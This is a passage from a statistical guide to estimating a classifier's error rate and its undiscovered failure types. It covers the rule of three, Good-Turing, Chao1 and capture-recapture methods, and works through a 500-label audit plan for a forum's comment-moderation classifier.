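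Poor estimates don't bias the result, but they can make it erratic. One error with a weight of 50 could double the estimated error rate. Li and colleagues use a simpler weight, an input's probability in use divided by its probability in testing, and suggest limiting it by taking some tests from a plain random draw. If these make up at least a fifth of the tests, no weight can exceed five.

### What a random sample can miss

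Suppose a fraction p of all inputs falls in a failure region. A single random label misses the region with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n labels miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each label has a p = 1% chance of landing in the region, the chance that n = 300 independent labels all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of reaching the region at least once.

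| Region's share of inputs | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A sample can include inputs from a region without revealing any errors there. If the classifier errs on only 30% of the inputs in a region that makes up 1% of the total, p is 0.3%, and there is a 41% chance that 300 labels will reveal no error in that region. The formula applies to one region at a time. With 20 separate regions of 1% each, a sample of 300 will miss about one on average.

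The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They look for the highest rate u that would still produce such a result with probability α:

(1 − u)ⁿ = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n)

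With α = 5% and n = 300, u is 0.99%. For more than about 30 labels, the rule of three gives a good approximation of this limit, 3/n, which is 1% here. Carter and Woolson warn against taking zero events as proof that a treatment is harmless. In their example, none of seven patients had hearing loss, which shows with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%, so the treatment could still cause hearing loss in a quarter of patients.

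Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much an error-free test should change someone's mind. Suppose they are unsure whether a failure occurs on 1% or 0.5% of inputs. 520 tests without a failure would multiply the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the two candidate rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.3. An error-free test that is strong evidence against common failures can therefore be almost no evidence against rare ones.

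All these figures assume independent random draws. If a sample of 300 comments consists of 60 groups of five near-copies, it is closer to a sample of 60, and the upper limit on the error rate when no errors are found is about 5% instead of 1%. The rule of three also does not apply to inputs chosen by a guided search.

### Estimating the failures that nobody has found

An error-free sample puts an upper bound on the total error rate. Once a sample contains errors, the user may want to know whether more kinds of failure remain. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology, where researchers use the species they have caught to estimate how many they haven't. It treats each software test as a captured animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

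The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next input reveals a new type = types seen exactly once ÷ inputs labelled

If exactly four failure types appear only once in 200 random labels, the chance that the next label reveals a new type is about 4/200, or 2%. This is because any of the 200 labels could equally have come last, and four of them would then have revealed a type that the other 199 had not.

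Böhme shows why this is better than stopping after a long run without discoveries. He ran an automated testing tool on an image-processing program and counted the paths it found through the code. Between 12 and 24 hours into the run, the Good-Turing estimate fell from 7 in a million to 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path rose from about 1.5 minutes to 15. Yet the time since the last new path was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, which made the search appear to be speeding up.

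A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen types as roughly a²/(2b), where a is the number of types seen once and b the number seen twice. With four types seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is about four more. This is a lower bound, because even a large number of very rare types would barely show up in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate is more reliable when some types are harder to find than others, because it estimates the combined probability of the unseen types rather than their number.

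Both estimates depend on how the user groups errors into types. Suppose the 200 labels contain 11 errors: four types seen once, two seen twice and one seen three times. If the user treats every error as its own type, the Good-Turing estimate is 11/200, or 5.5%, which is the error rate. If the user puts them all in one type, "harmful comment allowed", the estimate is 0. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to machine learning, treats the choice of grouping as a key step. A sensible rule is to put two errors in the same type if the same remedy would fix both. The user should choose the rule before looking at the estimate.

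A guided search can push the estimate towards zero even if most of the pool remains unexplored, because after finding a new type it labels similar inputs, and a type seen once is soon seen several times. Böhme's testing tool also adapts to what it finds, and he reports that the estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But his tool ran nearly a billion inputs in a week on the image-processing program, and the estimates covered only inputs that it could generate. With a few hundred labels, it is safer to apply Good-Turing to the random sample alone.

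The formula also gives 0 when the sample contains no failures, which is far too optimistic. For this case, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a version that counts every kind of behaviour, including correct behaviour, as a species. Any failure would then be a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a failure. For a classifier, the rule of three is simpler and does not depend on how behaviours are grouped into species.

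A user who recalculates the estimate after every label and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit that remains valid however often the user checks it. In their test on records of coding agents, they needed 3,045 labelled sessions on average to show that the chance of a new failure type was below 10%. They needed so many partly because they had divided at most 1,033 failed sessions into 538 types, fewer than two sessions per type. An automatic labeller, corrected by random checks, reduced the number of ground-truth labels to 896 but required 8,943 sessions. That could be a good tradeoff for a user who can easily run more queries.

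Capture-recapture estimates the number of failures from the overlap between two searches. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula, known as Lincoln-Petersen:

total = failures found by team 1 × failures found by team 2 ÷ failures found by both

If one team finds 20 failures, another finds 15 and five are the same, the second team has found a quarter of the first team's failures. Its 15 are therefore presumably a quarter of all failures, which makes the total 20 × 15/5 = 60. The teams have found 30 different failures between them, so about 30 remain to be found.

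This estimate is very rough. It would be 75 if the teams had shared four failures instead of five, and 50 if they had shared six. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which uses the method in astronomy, describes a correction for small numbers that lowers the estimate here to 55. The standard error is about 14, so anything from 30 to over 80 is plausible. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

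The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 failures, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. Each team finds 16 on average, and about 7.4 of these are found by both, so the formula gives a total of about 35. Such an underestimate is likely in practice, because people who look for failures tend to drift towards familiar, easy ones, as *STAR* (2024) notes of testers who probe language models.

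A guided search can distort the overlap in either direction. Two teams that follow the same algorithm's suggestions will find many of the same failures, which makes the estimated total too small. If the second team earns nothing for repeating the first team's finds, the overlap may be zero, and the formula then can't produce an estimate. The overlap also depends on how errors are grouped, since someone has to decide whether two errors are the same failure.

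*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses versions of the method that allow for unequal difficulty, and treats each batch of reports as a new capture. Its data come from 218 tasks in which crowd workers looked for bugs in apps. In one worked example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, seven of them reported in only one batch. The part of the formula that assumes equal difficulty estimates a total of 18 bugs, and the correction for unequal difficulty raises the estimate to 24.

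Wang and colleagues suggest closing a task once the number of bugs found reaches the predicted total and the prediction has stayed the same for two batches in a row. They report that this would have saved 30% of the cost while finding a median of 100% of the bugs. However, when they measured how quickly bugs arrived, their total was the number of bugs reported by the end of each task. If the 100% uses the same total, it leaves out any bug that nobody reported.

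### A plan for 500 labels

Suppose an online forum has bought a classifier that labels comments "allowed" or "violating" and returns a confidence. Moderators already review every comment with a confidence below 0.9, so the forum wants to find violating comments that the classifier allows with a confidence of at least 0.9. In a pool of recent comments, the classifier allows 150,000 with at least that confidence. The forum has a budget of 500 labels from trained moderators, who do not see the classifier's answer.

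| Stage | Labels | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 200 | 4 |
| Pool search, least confident first | 40 | 5 |
| Pool search, guided by regression | 80 | 18 |
| Crowd task | 60 | 16 |
| Confirmation round | 120 | 16 |
| Total | 500 | 59 |

Another user might reasonably split the labels differently. The audit gets the most because it is the only source for the overall error rate. If 200 labels revealed no errors, the upper limit on that rate would be 1.5%. The forum sets aside labels for the confirmation round before it starts searching, because it would otherwise be tempting to use them to find more errors.

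**Random audit.** Four errors in 200 labels give an error rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 5%. This suggests about 3,000 errors among the 150,000 comments. Two of the four errors are in comments that mix two languages, and the other two have nothing obvious in common.

**Pool search.** As a baseline, the forum labels the 40 comments on which the classifier is least confident. The classifier's confidence on these is about 0.9, so the forum should expect four errors, and it finds five. It then fits a regression to the labels collected so far and uses it to choose 80 more comments to label. These contain 18 errors and suggest two patterns. The classifier was wrong on 12 of the 30 mixed-language comments labelled during the search and on five of the eight about football.

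**Crowd task.** Workers look through the public forum for violating comments that the classifier allows. A program rejects any comment that does not meet the confidence threshold, so the moderators label only the 60 that do. They confirm that 16 are errors, a success rate similar to the one in Beat the Machine. Seven of the 16 comments quote another person, which suggests a third pattern. The 500-label budget does not cover the workers' pay.

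In the confirmation round, the forum takes each of the three patterns and draws 40 new comments at random from all those that fit its description and that the classifier confidently allowed. The description can use only features visible without a label, such as language or topic. "Insulting comments about football" would not work, because a moderator would first have to decide which comments were insulting.

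The forum then tests whether each region's error rate is above average. The audit puts the average at 2%, but it could be as high as 5%, so the forum uses 5% to be cautious. At that rate, 40 comments would contain six or more errors only 1.4% of the time. Six errors is therefore a suitable minimum, even though testing three patterns gives three chances of a false alarm.

| Suspected region | Errors during the search | Errors in 40 new comments | Verdict |
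|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-language comments | 12 of 30 | 11 | Confirmed |
| Comments about football | 5 of 8 | 1 | Rejected |
| Comments that quote someone | 7 finds from the crowd | 4 | Undecided |

The football pattern had looked the strongest, with an error rate of 63%. But the search had concentrated on mixed-language comments, and four of the five football errors were in those comments. Most football comments on the forum are in one language, and the classifier handles them normally.

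Chance could also have produced such a pattern. The classifier was wrong on 18 of the 80 comments (22.5%) that the guided search chose. If a word unrelated to the errors appears in eight of those comments, the chance that at least five of the eight are errors is about 1.7%. But if the forum checks 50 such words, the chance that at least one shows a pattern this strong is about 58%.

The false pattern disappears in the new comments because neither the search nor the person who noticed the pattern influenced which ones were drawn. The forum must therefore leave the original eight out of the test. Including them would give six errors in 48, or 12.5%, which still looks like a problem. One error in 40 rules out an error rate anywhere near 63%, but it does not prove that football comments are entirely normal, since the true rate could be as high as 13%.

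The error rate for mixed-language comments in the new draws is 28%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 44%. As expected, this is lower than the 40% seen during the search, because the search chose the comments the classifier was most likely to get wrong. About 4,500 of the confidently allowed comments mix languages, and roughly 1,240 of these are probably errors. If moderators reviewed this 3% of the comments, they might catch about 40% of the confident errors.

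The result for quotations is unclear. Four errors in 40 comments is twice the cautious average of 5%, but that could easily be luck. With 40 draws, the test confirms a region about 96% of the time if its true error rate is 25%, but only 57% of the time if the rate is 15%. The forum could draw another 80 comments, as long as it chooses that number in advance. If it kept drawing until the result looked significant, it would eventually confirm many patterns that aren't real.

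Altogether, the forum found 59 errors with 500 labels. Reporting this as a 12% error rate would overstate the classifier's error rate, since 12% is six times the audit's estimate.

In the audit, two kinds of error occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next randomly sampled label reveals a new kind is 2/200, or 1%. Random sampling would therefore need about 100 more labels to find one. The search is worth continuing if learning about another kind of failure is worth at least the cost of those labels to the forum, or if a guided search or crowd task can find one more cheaply. Guo and colleagues list a coverage target among the usual stopping conditions for coverage-guided testing, but it is less useful here because coverage is a poor guide to how many failures remain.

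### Signs that a search has gone wrong

- Most of the finds are near-copies. The forum may have found 18 errors but only two kinds of failure. It should count kinds as well as errors, and limit how many labels the search can spend on one kind before the confirmation round.

- Nearly all the errors are just above the threshold. If 15 of the 18 errors had confidences between 0.90 and 0.92, the search would have done little that least-confident-first could not do. An SDR close to that of the random sample is another sign of this. The forum could raise the threshold, or rank the comments by something other than confidence.

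- The judges often disagree about the finds. Suppose two moderators disagree on 5% of the comments in the audit but on 40% of the supposed errors from the search. The search is then probably finding ambiguous comments rather than clear mistakes. The forum should recount the errors without the disputed ones, and may need to clarify its rules before it blames the classifier.

- The search does no better than a simple method. The guided search had an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 2% for random sampling and 12.5% for least-confident-first. The advantage over random sampling is clear, but the advantage over least-confident-first could be luck, because the baseline had only 40 labels. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 220 labels for each method. With a budget of 500, the forum can recognise only a large improvement, and if it doesn't see one, it loses little by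 using the simpler method.
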